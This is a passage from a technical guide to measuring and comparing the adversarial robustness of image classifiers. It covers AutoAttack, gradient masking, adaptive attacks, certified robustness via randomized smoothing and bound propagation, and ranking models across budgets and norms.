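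Testing several budgets below that limit is safer than relying on one. Attacks can succeed with smaller changes to medical images than to ordinary photographs, according to earlier work described in *LatAtk*. At 4/255, every candidate might therefore score close to zero, and evaluators might need a smaller budget to separate them. Rankings can also reverse as the budget grows, as they did for Liu and colleagues' two ResNet-152 models. Evaluators should fix the budgets before they see any results so that they can't choose one that favours a preferred model.

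Physical changes need limits in physical units. For a patch, the limit might be the largest sticker someone could attach without a passer-by reporting it. For fog, it might be the lowest visibility at which the operator lets the vehicle drive. ImageNet-C's five severity levels for fog do not correspond to visibility in metres, so the evaluator has to compare them with images recorded where the system will operate.

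## Measuring one model's robustness reliably

Once the threat model and budget are fixed, an evaluator can measure the share of images a candidate model still classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack overstates this share, so a reliable measurement needs strong attacks, a proof of robustness, or both. Most evaluations start with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used to produce many of the figures above.

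### AutoAttack step by step

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack because papers often overstated their models' robustness. Common causes were a badly chosen step size and reliance on a single attack. AutoAttack needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard.

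The first attack, APGD-CE, is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It runs for 100 steps, each meant to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class. The step size starts at twice the budget, so a single step can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. The attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image it has found.

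The second attack, APGD-T, moves in the same way but uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form, with z standing for the model's scores and y for the true class:

DLR loss = −(z of y − highest score of any other class) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

If the true class scores 9 and the next two score 5 and 1, the loss is −4 ÷ 8 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, but would change the cross-entropy loss a lot. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

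The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. It treats the boundary between the true class and a rival class as flat, moves the image to that boundary and then pulls it back towards the original. The last attack, Square, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares in the image, keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error, and queries the model up to 5,000 times.

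### What each attack adds

Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks, each labelled with the first author of the paper that introduced it. The budget is 8/255 or very close to it, and each middle column gives the accuracy under one attack alone.

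| Network | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same result, and combining all four attacks lowers it by only 0.3 points. On each of the other networks, at least one attack fails badly. Pang's network would look twice as robust as Mądry's if tested with APGD-CE alone, although APGD-T makes it misclassify every image. APGD-T was the most dependable single attack. Across the 49 models, it was always less than 12 points behind the best attack, while APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind, Square up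 to 70 and FAB up to 59.

In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched parts of AutoAttack on and off for four models and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For three sound models, the first two attacks, APGD-CE and APGD-T, produced nearly all the successful attacks. On one of them, the share of test images successfully attacked rose from 28.6% after APGD-CE to 32.2% after APGD-T. FAB and Square didn't raise it further, although they took more than three-quarters of the running time. On the fourth model, whose defence works by hiding its gradients, Square raised the share from 75.6% to 86.5%. A team can therefore use the first two attacks to screen versions of a model during development, but it needs Square for the final measurement because it doesn't know beforehand whether its model hides its gradients.

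Shortened versions of AutoAttack also make results hard to compare across papers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, which gives accuracies about half a percentage point above those on the RobustBench leaderboard. The difference is harmless within one paper, where every model is tested the same way, but it could reverse a close ranking when results are compared with published figures.

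### Gradient masking and how to notice it

APGD-CE failed on Atzmon's and Pang's networks because of gradient masking, a defect that makes a model look robust by leaving attacks without a useful gradient. The model still misclassifies some inputs within the perturbation budget, and an attacker can find them with another method.

Rounding alone can cause masking. Software usually stores scores and probabilities to about seven significant digits. If the true class's score is 20 higher than that of the only other class, the model gives the true class a probability about two parts in a billion below 1, which rounds to exactly 1. The part of the cross-entropy gradient that would lower the true class's score then becomes zero. If the gap is 110, the other class's probability also rounds to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD never moves the image. Croce and Hein confirmed this cause on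 Atzmon's network by dividing all its scores by a constant, which made PGD far more effective without changing any of the network's predictions.

The clearest sign of masking is a query-only attack that beats a gradient attack. Square only queries the network, so it has less information than the gradient-based APGD-CE and should do worse, as it does on Mądry's network. But Square cut the accuracy of Pang's network to 35.8%, while APGD-CE left it at 89.5%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. *RobustBench* added the warning because of Xiao's network. Running Square from 30 random starting points instead of one cut that network's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%, so AutoAttack had found the weakness but still overstated how robust the network was.

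The warning means that the gradient attacks are missing errors, but it does not by itself mean that the model is weak. Square was the best single attack on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, including one with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%.

A second sign, that more attack steps do not lower accuracy further, is ambiguous. Accuracy can stop falling because the attack has found nearly every adversarial example it can, or because the gradient is zero and extra steps change nothing. *MemLoss* (2025) found that extra steps and restarts lowered its model's robust accuracy only slightly, and concluded that the model was free of gradient masking. That conclusion needs support from a different kind of attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network kept 51.3% accuracy after 50 steps of PGD but only 42.4% under AutoAttack.

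Testing with an unlimited budget is more decisive. If an attacker may change every pixel value by up to the full 255 steps, any image can become any other, so true robust accuracy is zero for every model that predicts more than one class. An attack that leaves 20% accuracy at this budget is failing, and its results at 4/255 are suspect too. Accuracy that rises with the budget points to the same fault, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

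Gradient masking appears in ordinary models as well as in defences. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two networks that read voting ballots, although nobody had designed them to resist attack. The networks often assigned all the probability to one of the two possible answers, and rounding made the gradients zero. On a third network, the success of APGD did not rise steadily with the budget. A modified DLR loss overcame the zero gradients.

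### Defences that failed later

Researchers have repeatedly reported robustness that disappeared under better attacks. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, Talluri (2026) recounts how Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and broke seven, one of them only partly. Their results made it standard to ask for an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence under test.

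By 2020 many papers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences. People who design a defence tend to design weak attacks on it, which is one reason to have someone else test a model before release.

Croce and Hein tested defences with AutoAttack and found that one with a reported robust accuracy of 64.3% on MNIST had none. On CIFAR-10, one defence fell from 32.3% to 0.3%. Another fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, which put it well behind Mądry's network, although it had previously looked much more robust.

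The pattern continued in 2025. According to Talluri, Li and colleagues found that even TRADES, a widely trusted training method, can mask gradients with certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight β. Talluri also describes an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The attack targets losses in which one term's gradient is so much larger than the other's that it sends the search in a poor direction. A well-known training method and a good AutoAttack score are therefore useful evidence, but a model with both still needs the checks above.

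Talluri developed software that screens models for gradient masking before the computationally intensive attacks begin, and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masked gradients. This self-reported figure covers only flagged cases, so it does not measure how many masked models the software misses.

### Why some systems need adaptive attacks

AutoAttack assumes a model that gives the same answer every time and has usable gradients. The RobustBench leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, give random outputs, or solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. Its maintainers say these features usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Many deployed systems have one of these features, so a buyer often can't rely on AutoAttack, the standard test.

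#### Preprocessing

Suppose a system rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A value of 118 becomes 112. Raising it to 119 still gives 112, so the gradient is zero. But raising 118 to 122 gives 128, so the rounding turns a change of 4 into a change of 16. An attacker can get around the zero gradient with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the real rounding when computing the prediction, but ignores it or replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient.

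*Keep It Real* (2025) tests systems that compress and then restore each image to remove an attacker's changes. A system using the Hyperprior compression model stayed accurate under attacks that used gradients computed through the compression step, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and under BPDA, which uses a substitute gradient. Two other compression models, which restore more realistic detail, lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. Preprocessing can therefore provide some real protection, but the standard attacks would not have distinguished these two models from Hyperprior. At a budget of 16/255, the substitute gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, so an evaluator should try both.

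#### Randomness

If a model adds noise or picks a random transformation for each image, the gradient changes from run to run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs on the same image before each attack step. Croce and Hein used 20 runs per step to test several random defences. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 47.6% to 9.9% for one defence and from 40.8% to 18.2% for another.

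Evaluating a randomized model also requires a clear rule for what counts as robust. Suppose the model misclassifies an altered image 5% of the time. If the runs are independent, an attacker who can submit the image 30 times has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95³⁰). An evaluator should therefore test each altered image as many times as the attacker could submit it.

Diffusion-based purification combines both difficulties. It adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove the noise along with the attacker's changes. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found two errors in earlier tests, which computed the gradient through the generative model incorrectly and purified each image only once. With both errors corrected, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the system took a majority vote over several purified copies.

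#### Detectors

Some systems add a detector that rejects suspicious images. AutoAttack only tries to change the classifier's label, so a detector may catch nearly all of its images. An attacker who knows about the detector will look for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. The adaptive attack can do this by adding a second term to its loss:

attack loss = classification loss − λ · detector's suspicion score

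The evaluator raises λ if the detector catches the images and lowers it if the classifier labels them correctly. An attack should count as successful only if the image passes the detector. The evaluator should also report the share of ordinary images that the detector wrongly rejects, because a detector that rejected every image would block every attack but be useless.

#### Automated attackers

Adaptive attacks have needed expert work, but that may be changing. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can break published image defences without human help. A system attacks each defence by altering 1,000 images within the budget. When the images are left unaltered, the defences average 85.8% accuracy. Talluri reports that one early system broke 75% of the simplified exercises but only 13% of the defences in real research code, while another broke 54% and 21%. Those systems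 date from around early 2025, so an evaluator should not assume that an unusual defence is too much trouble for today's attackers to break.

### Why poor transfer does not show safety

If a developer reports that images made to fool other models rarely fool theirs, that result covers only attackers who use those other models. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), Yu, Xu and Ghamisi attacked six models that compare satellite images taken at different times. Direct attacks could severely corrupt the final predictions, while attacks transferred from one model to another were considerably weaker.

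RobustBench reports that images made to fool adversarially trained models transfer poorly to standard models. Someone who ran only this transfer test would conclude that standard models are robust, even though a direct attack breaks nearly all of them.

A transfer test can still estimate the risk from an attacker who has no access to the model, but only for the substitute models tested. A determined attacker could try many more or train a closer copy. The test can also expose masking, because if images made on another model succeed much more often than a direct attack with full access, the direct attack is too weak.

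### Checking a medical benchmark

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025) compares five networks that classify magnified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The main result is that an adversarially trained ConvNeXt kept about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than 25 percentage points ahead of the next best network. The researchers conclude that ConvNeXt's design makes it easier to defend than networks built for mobile devices.

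Neethunath and colleagues tested on 660 of their 3,297 images. They trained each network once, against ten-step PGD at 2/255, and tested it at 4/255. The paper describes AutoAttack as four attacks but lists settings only for APGD-CE and Square. The usual DLR loss cannot be computed with two classes because there is no third-highest score. That explains why APGD-T is missing, but not why FAB is. The table gives the results for the adversarially trained networks.

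| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | APGD-CE and Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.2% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.2% | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.5% | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 82.3% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |

Three of the networks are more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, EfficientNet-B2 by 34 points. An attack that works should lower accuracy. EfficientNet-B2 is also less accurate on clean images than always answering "benign" would be, which is right about 55% of the time. It scores 0.39 and ResNet-50 scores 0.45 on a measure of how well a network ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Either training failed for these networks or the test code has a fault. Either way, ConvNeXt's lead over them is poor evidence about network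 design.

ConvNeXt's results look more believable. Its accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger, and its clean accuracy is only 5.5 points lower than with standard training. But with standard training, ConvNeXt kept 12.7% accuracy under the two attacks, while the other four networks kept 0.3% or less. Hesse and colleagues found that the full AutoAttack reduced nearly all standard ImageNet models to below 10%. The tasks differ, so this only suggests that the two attacks miss some of ConvNeXt's errors.

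The missing DLR attack may matter less here than usual. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of that difference. The directions differ only when rounding interferes, as it did in the ballot networks. RobustBench found that most adversarially trained models are underconfident, so this problem is less likely in the adversarially trained ConvNeXt, but the paper does not rule it out.

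Someone with the model could easily check the 73.8% figure by rerunning APGD on the difference between the class scores, adding FAB and several restarts of Square, and confirming that accuracy reaches zero at an unlimited perturbation budget. Until then, 73.8% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, based on two attacks. With 660 test images, chance could move the figure by about 3.4 points either way, and a second training run might move it further. A clinic would also need to know how many of the errors were missed cancers, which cannot be determined from overall accuracy.

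### Proving robustness with random noise

Certified accuracy is based on a proof, so weak attacks cannot inflate it. The main method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established in 2019 as a way to certify robustness in the ℓ2 norm.

The method builds a new classifier around an existing one. It makes many copies of the image, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, and p is more than one half, then no change smaller than R in the ℓ2 norm can alter the answer:

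R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.64 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

The proof works because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. For any original classifier, a shift of size s leaves the label with a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the guaranteed probability from 90% to 75%. A shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, and another label could win.

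A radius of 0.64 is small for a full-sized image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each value by 0.64 ÷ √150,528 = 0.00165, or 0.42 of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by 4 steps gives an ℓ2 change of about 6.1, nearly ten times the certified radius. Certifying a radius of 6.1 with σ = 0.5 would require p to differ from 1 by less than one part in 10³³, and confirming that would take more samples than anyone could draw. However, the certificate covers some changes outside the usual ImageNet budget, such as changing a single value by 163 steps.

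Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling and uses a value that p is very likely to exceed. Suppose all the noisy copies get the same label and the evaluator accepts a 0.1% chance of error. With 1,000 copies, p is at least 0.9931 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation increases it by only about half. If one classification takes a millisecond, 100,000 copies take 100 seconds per image, or about 28 hours for a test set of 1,000 images.

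The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes the vote. A team that certifies it and then installs the original network to save time has no guarantee for the network it installed. Voting takes fewer noisy copies than certification, but even 100 per frame would be a heavy load for a driving camera. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides detail in the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 127 steps out of 255, so the original network must learn to classify very noisy images.

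Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies before classifying them. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image alters each value by only a third of a 1/255 step. These percentages cannot be compared with AutoAttack results at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

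### Proving robustness with bounds on each layer

Bound propagation suits ℓ∞ budgets and does not need sampling. It starts with the range of each pixel value within the budget and works out the possible range of every number in the network, layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible final score of the true class is higher than the highest of every other class, no change within the budget can cause an error.

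The ranges contain every possible value but are often too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy a value between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but simple ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2 because they ignore that the two copies move together. This excess can grow with every layer until the method can't prove that a robust network is robust. Better methods track how the values depend on one another, which requires more computation. Exact methods don't scale to large networks, and RobustBench notes that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

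Training can make a network easier to certify, as it did for the MNIST network with the 93.32% guarantee. AutoAttack left that network with 93.96% accuracy, so its true robust accuracy at that budget lies within a range of 0.64 points. Few models have figures this close. According to RobustBench, certified values often fall far below a model's true robustness, especially if certification played no part in training. A large gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack may therefore come from a weak proof, a weak attack or both.

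A certificate also depends on the software that produced it. Talluri reports that a test suite called SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three established verification programs. An evaluator can look for such bugs by running strong attacks on the certified images. A single successful attack within the certified budget means the proof, the software or the test set-up is wrong. Randomized smoothing is an exception, because sampling gives each certificate a small chance of error, so a very small share of failures is expected.

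## Comparing several models across attacks

Once each model has a reliable robustness figure, an evaluator can often discard most of the candidates before deciding how much accuracy to give up for robustness. Only the models on the Pareto frontier need to stay, because for every other model, another candidate is at least as good on all measures and better on at least one.

### Filtering 21 ImageNet models

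Reznik and colleagues report clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy for 21 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, all on the same 1,000 images at a budget of 4/255. The table labels each model with the first author of the paper it came from. The last column shows which models stay on the frontier if the evaluator also prefers smaller models.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | On the frontier if size counts |
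|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L (Liu) | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% | yes |
| Swin-L (Xu) | 196.8 | 79.0% | 61.4% | no |
| ConvNeXt-L (Singh) | 198.1 | 78.1% | 60.5% | no |
| ConvNeXt-L (Liu) | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% | no |
| ConvNeXt-B (Singh) | 88.8 | 77.1% | 58.5% | yes |
| Swin-B (Xu) | 87.8 | 77.6% | 57.7% | yes |
| ViT-B (Singh) | 87.1 | 76.8% | 56.0% | yes |
| Swin-L (Rodríguez-Muñoz) | 196.5 | 79.6% | 55.5% | no |
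| ConvNeXt-S (Singh) | 50.3 | 75.0% | 53.6% | yes |
| Swin-B (Rodríguez-Muñoz) | 87.8 | 79.1% | 53.1% | yes |
| ConvNeXt-T (Singh) | 28.6 | 73.4% | 50.1% | yes |
| ViT-B (Liu) | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% | no |
| XCiT-L12 (Debenedetti) | 103.8 | 75.8% | 49.6% | no |
| Peng's model | 104.1 | 74.6% | 49.6% | no |
| ViT-S (Singh) | 22.8 | 73.4% | 49.5% | yes |
| XCiT-M12 (Debenedetti) | 46.4 | 75.3% | 47.0% | yes |
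| XCiT-S12 (Debenedetti) | 26.3 | 74.5% | 43.1% | yes |
| Wide-ResNet-50 (Chen) | 68.9 | 69.6% | 42.4% | no |
| ResNet-101 (Liu) | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% | no |
| Wide-ResNet-50 (Salman) | 68.9 | 70.5% | 40.0% | no |
| Swin-B (Mo) | 87.8 | 75.3% | 38.8% | no |

Mo's Swin-B and Debenedetti's XCiT-M12 both have 75.3% clean accuracy, but under AutoAttack Mo's model falls to 38.8% and XCiT-M12 to 47.0%. XCiT-M12 is also about half the size, so Mo's model has no advantage in the table. A buyer could not have predicted its weakness from the Swin-B design alone, because the other two Swin-B models keep 53.1% and 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

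If only clean and AutoAttack accuracy count, Liu's Swin-L beats all 20 other models on both. Among the 17 models that do not come from Liu's group, only Rodríguez-Muñoz's Swin-L and Xu's Swin-L are on the frontier. Xu's is 0.6 points lower in clean accuracy and 5.9 points higher in robust accuracy.

Counting size as a third measure expands the frontier from one model to ten. Every extra measure gives a weak model another way to stay on the frontier, so the evaluator should use only measures that matter to the system and should not count two estimates of the same quantity separately. For example, PGD and AutoAttack both estimate robust accuracy at 4/255, and for each model the lower result is closer to the true value. Adding PGD accuracy as a separate measure would put Xu's Swin-L back on the frontier, because it keeps 64.4% accuracy under a hundred steps of PGD, while Liu's keeps 63.9%.

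A frontier also depends on which models are compared. Reznik and colleagues left out three models built on Liu's ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, including MixedNUTS, and one of them might have displaced the winner.

### Robust models can still disagree with people

Reznik and colleagues collected these figures for a different purpose, to find out whether robust classifiers sort images into categories as people do. They found that current ones don't.

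The study used a generative network to make 1,008 images. Each image led two of Liu's four classifiers in the table to favour different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, ten per image. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time.

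The 50% average follows from the design, because the two classifiers always disagree. Exactly one of them matches any given person, so their rates must add up to 100%. One classifier could still have matched people nearly every time, but none did, even on images where all ten people agreed.

The 17 other models provide a better test because the researchers did not use them to make the images. On average, those models matched a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. A model's agreement with people was not significantly related to its size, clean accuracy or accuracy under PGD. These results do not contradict the robustness figures, because the images were not small alterations of photographs. But ranking high in the table is not evidence that a model will handle strange images as a person would.

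The experiment also shows why each candidate needs its own attack. The four targeted classifiers agreed with people only about half the time on images altered to attack them, but 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images altered to attack the other three. If an evaluator attacks one candidate and reuses the altered images on the rest, the attacked candidate will probably look worse than it should relative to the others.

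### When robustness curves cross

Every robust accuracy in the table is for one budget, and the order of the models can change at another. Their robustness curves, which plot robust accuracy against the budget, show where. Suppose the smallest changes that make two models wrong on five test images are these, in colour steps:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4 steps | Accuracy at 8 steps |
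|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Model B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Larger of the two | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 100% | 80% | 40% |

A gets twice as many images right as B at 4 steps, but none at 8 steps, where B still gets two. The curves cross at 6 steps, so an evaluator who tested only one budget would choose a model without knowing that the other does better at other budgets.

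Dong and colleagues argued for comparing models with curves because they found that the models' ranking can change as the budget or the number of attack steps grows. Scionis and colleagues examined this problem on 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. In one CIFAR-10 example, a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks has 70.3% accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while a model by Maini, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, has 58.9%. At larger budgets, Maini's model is more accurate.

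Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 attacks, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞ attacks, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

Some of those shifts in rank reflect small differences in accuracy. At the usual ℓ2 budget, five of the CIFAR-10 models have between 64.2% and 65.8% accuracy, so a gain or loss of less than two points can move a model several places. The evaluator should look at the vertical distance between two curves as well as their order. Crossings also matter only at budgets that the threat model allows. If a clinic has established that changes above 3/255 could erase a real lesion, it can ignore a crossing at 6/255.

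### Attack and defence frontiers

Scionis and colleagues build their curves from two frontiers. The attack frontier for a model takes, for each image, the smallest harmful change found by any attack in a pool. This gives the lowest curve the pool can produce. The defence frontier for a group of models takes, for each image, the largest of the models' smallest harmful changes, as in the last row of the example. No single model necessarily reaches this frontier. In the example, the defence frontier has 100% clean accuracy, while each model has 80%.

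Running every attack at full strength is slow, so Scionis and colleagues select a smaller set of attacks that comes close to the attack frontier within a fixed number of passes through the model. They tested sets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. On 13 models not used to choose the attacks, the 12,000-pass set lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average at the usual ℓ2 perturbation budgets, but AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the results are unreliable for models that hide their gradients.

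Their Defense Optimality Index, or DOI, reduces each curve to one number:

DOI = area under the model's robustness curve ÷ area under the defence frontier

The area under a robustness curve equals the average size of the smallest harmful change. In the example, that average is 4.8 steps for A, 5.4 for B and 7.0 for the defence frontier, so A has a DOI of 69% and B has 77%. Adding another model to the group can raise the frontier and lower every DOI, but it cannot reverse the order of A and B, because both of their averages are divided by the frontier's.

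Ranking models by DOI instead of accuracy at a single attack budget can change which one comes first. Rodríguez-Muñoz's model has the highest AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 of the ten ImageNet models, 53.9%, but its DOI under ℓ∞ attacks is only 75.0%. Three models by Singh have slightly lower accuracy at 4/255, between 51.3% and 53.8%, but higher DOIs of 83.9%, 82.0% and 79.5%. Rodríguez-Muñoz's curve must therefore fall below each of theirs at some budget.

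Scionis and colleagues present the DOI as a ranking that requires no choice of budget, but it gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the whole group fails. That includes budgets no plausible attacker could use. In the example, B has the higher DOI because of two images that withstand changes of up to 10 and 12 steps. If the threat model stops at 4 steps, the evaluator can count every larger value as 4. The averages then become 3.2 for A and 2.6 for B, which puts A ahead. An area limited in this way is a better basis for a safety comparison than the full DOI, but the evaluator should still look at the curves.

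### Mean and worst-case accuracy over attacks

A model's mean accuracy across several attacks can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack. Suppose a model is correct on 60 of 100 images under each of two attacks, for a mean accuracy of 60%. It withstands both attacks on 60 images if they break the same 40, but on only 20 if the two sets of 40 don't overlap. Its worst-case accuracy can therefore be anything from 20% to 60%. To find it, the evaluator has to save the result for each image under each attack.

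Clean accuracy narrows the range. The model can end up with 20% only if it gets all 100 clean images right. If its clean accuracy is 80%, the same 20 images count as errors under both attacks, and each attack breaks 20 more. At least 40 images then withstand both. In general:

worst-case accuracy ≥ accuracy under attack 1 + accuracy under attack 2 − clean accuracy

The right way to combine the results depends on the threat. An attacker who can try both attacks on every image succeeds if either works, so worst-case accuracy is the relevant figure. If the attacker must pick one attack in advance and use it on every image, the relevant figure is the lower of the two accuracies. For accidental disturbances such as fog and blur, a mean weighted by how often each occurs is suitable.

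Averaging a model's accuracy over several attacks makes little sense when the attacks share a norm and a budget, because they all search the same set of allowed changes to an image. Xiao's network, which Croce and Hein tested, averaged 43.0% accuracy over the four attacks in AutoAttack, but it classified only 18.5% of the images correctly under all four.

Attacks in different norms change an image in different ways, and training against one norm may give little protection against another. The next table shows five of Scionis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models at the usual budgets (12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞). Each figure is the lower of two results, one from AutoAttack and one from their largest set of attacks.

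| Model | Trained against | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade | ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 54.7% | 43.1% |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.5% | 49.8% | 35.5% |
| Cui | ℓ∞ | 9.5% | 70.1% | 67.8% | 49.1% | 9.5% |
| Gowal | ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.5% | 45.7% | 7.8% |
| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% | 44.9% | 35.5% |

Cui's and Jiang's models have almost the same mean, but an ℓ1 attacker leaves Cui's with 9.5% accuracy. On the ℓ∞ track alone, Cui's would look nearly twice as good as Jiang's. Rade's model has the highest mean and the highest minimum accuracy across attacks, even though its training used only ℓ2 attacks. An attacker who can choose the norm separately for each image might reduce its accuracy below 43.1%.

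MultiRobustBench, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to compare models across many attacks. Talluri reports that it tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each, or 180 attack settings. The models' worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, even where their average had improved. This is a serious warning, but how serious depends on the strongest settings tested. Adding a stronger attack can only lower worst-case accuracy, and a strong enough attack will reduce any model's to zero. A worst-case comparison should therefore include every attack that the threat model allows, and no others.

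Later studies have examined different questions or used different measures. Talluri reports that in 2025 Dai and colleagues studied models that learn to resist new kinds of attack without losing resistance to old ones. They tried more than 100 combinations of attacks, but their method doesn't guarantee resistance to kinds of attack missing from training.

Talluri also tested ten robust CIFAR-10 models in several norms. On average, a model's lowest accuracy in any norm was 23.5 points below its ℓ∞ accuracy, and its mean accuracy across norms was 12.3 points below. The paper's abstract calls 23.5 points the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in its results that gap is 11.2 points. These gaps depend heavily on the perturbation budgets. For Cui's and Gowal's models in the table above, accuracy drops by more than 58 points from ℓ∞ to ℓ1.

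### Scores that combine several qualities

Hesse and colleagues rank models by a single score, QUBA (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy), which combines nine qualities: clean accuracy, robustness to attacks, robustness to corruptions, robustness to changes of domain, calibration, balance between classes, attention to the object over its background, reliance on shape over texture, and model size. To put these measures on one scale, they express each as a distance from the average model in standard deviations. Users can set the weights themselves, and can reverse the weight on shape if texture matters more to them.

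A score of this kind helps to shorten a long list of models for general use. Its drawback for safety decisions is that a strength in one quality can offset a dangerous weakness in another. With equal weights, being one standard deviation smaller than average makes up for being one standard deviation worse than average at resisting attacks.

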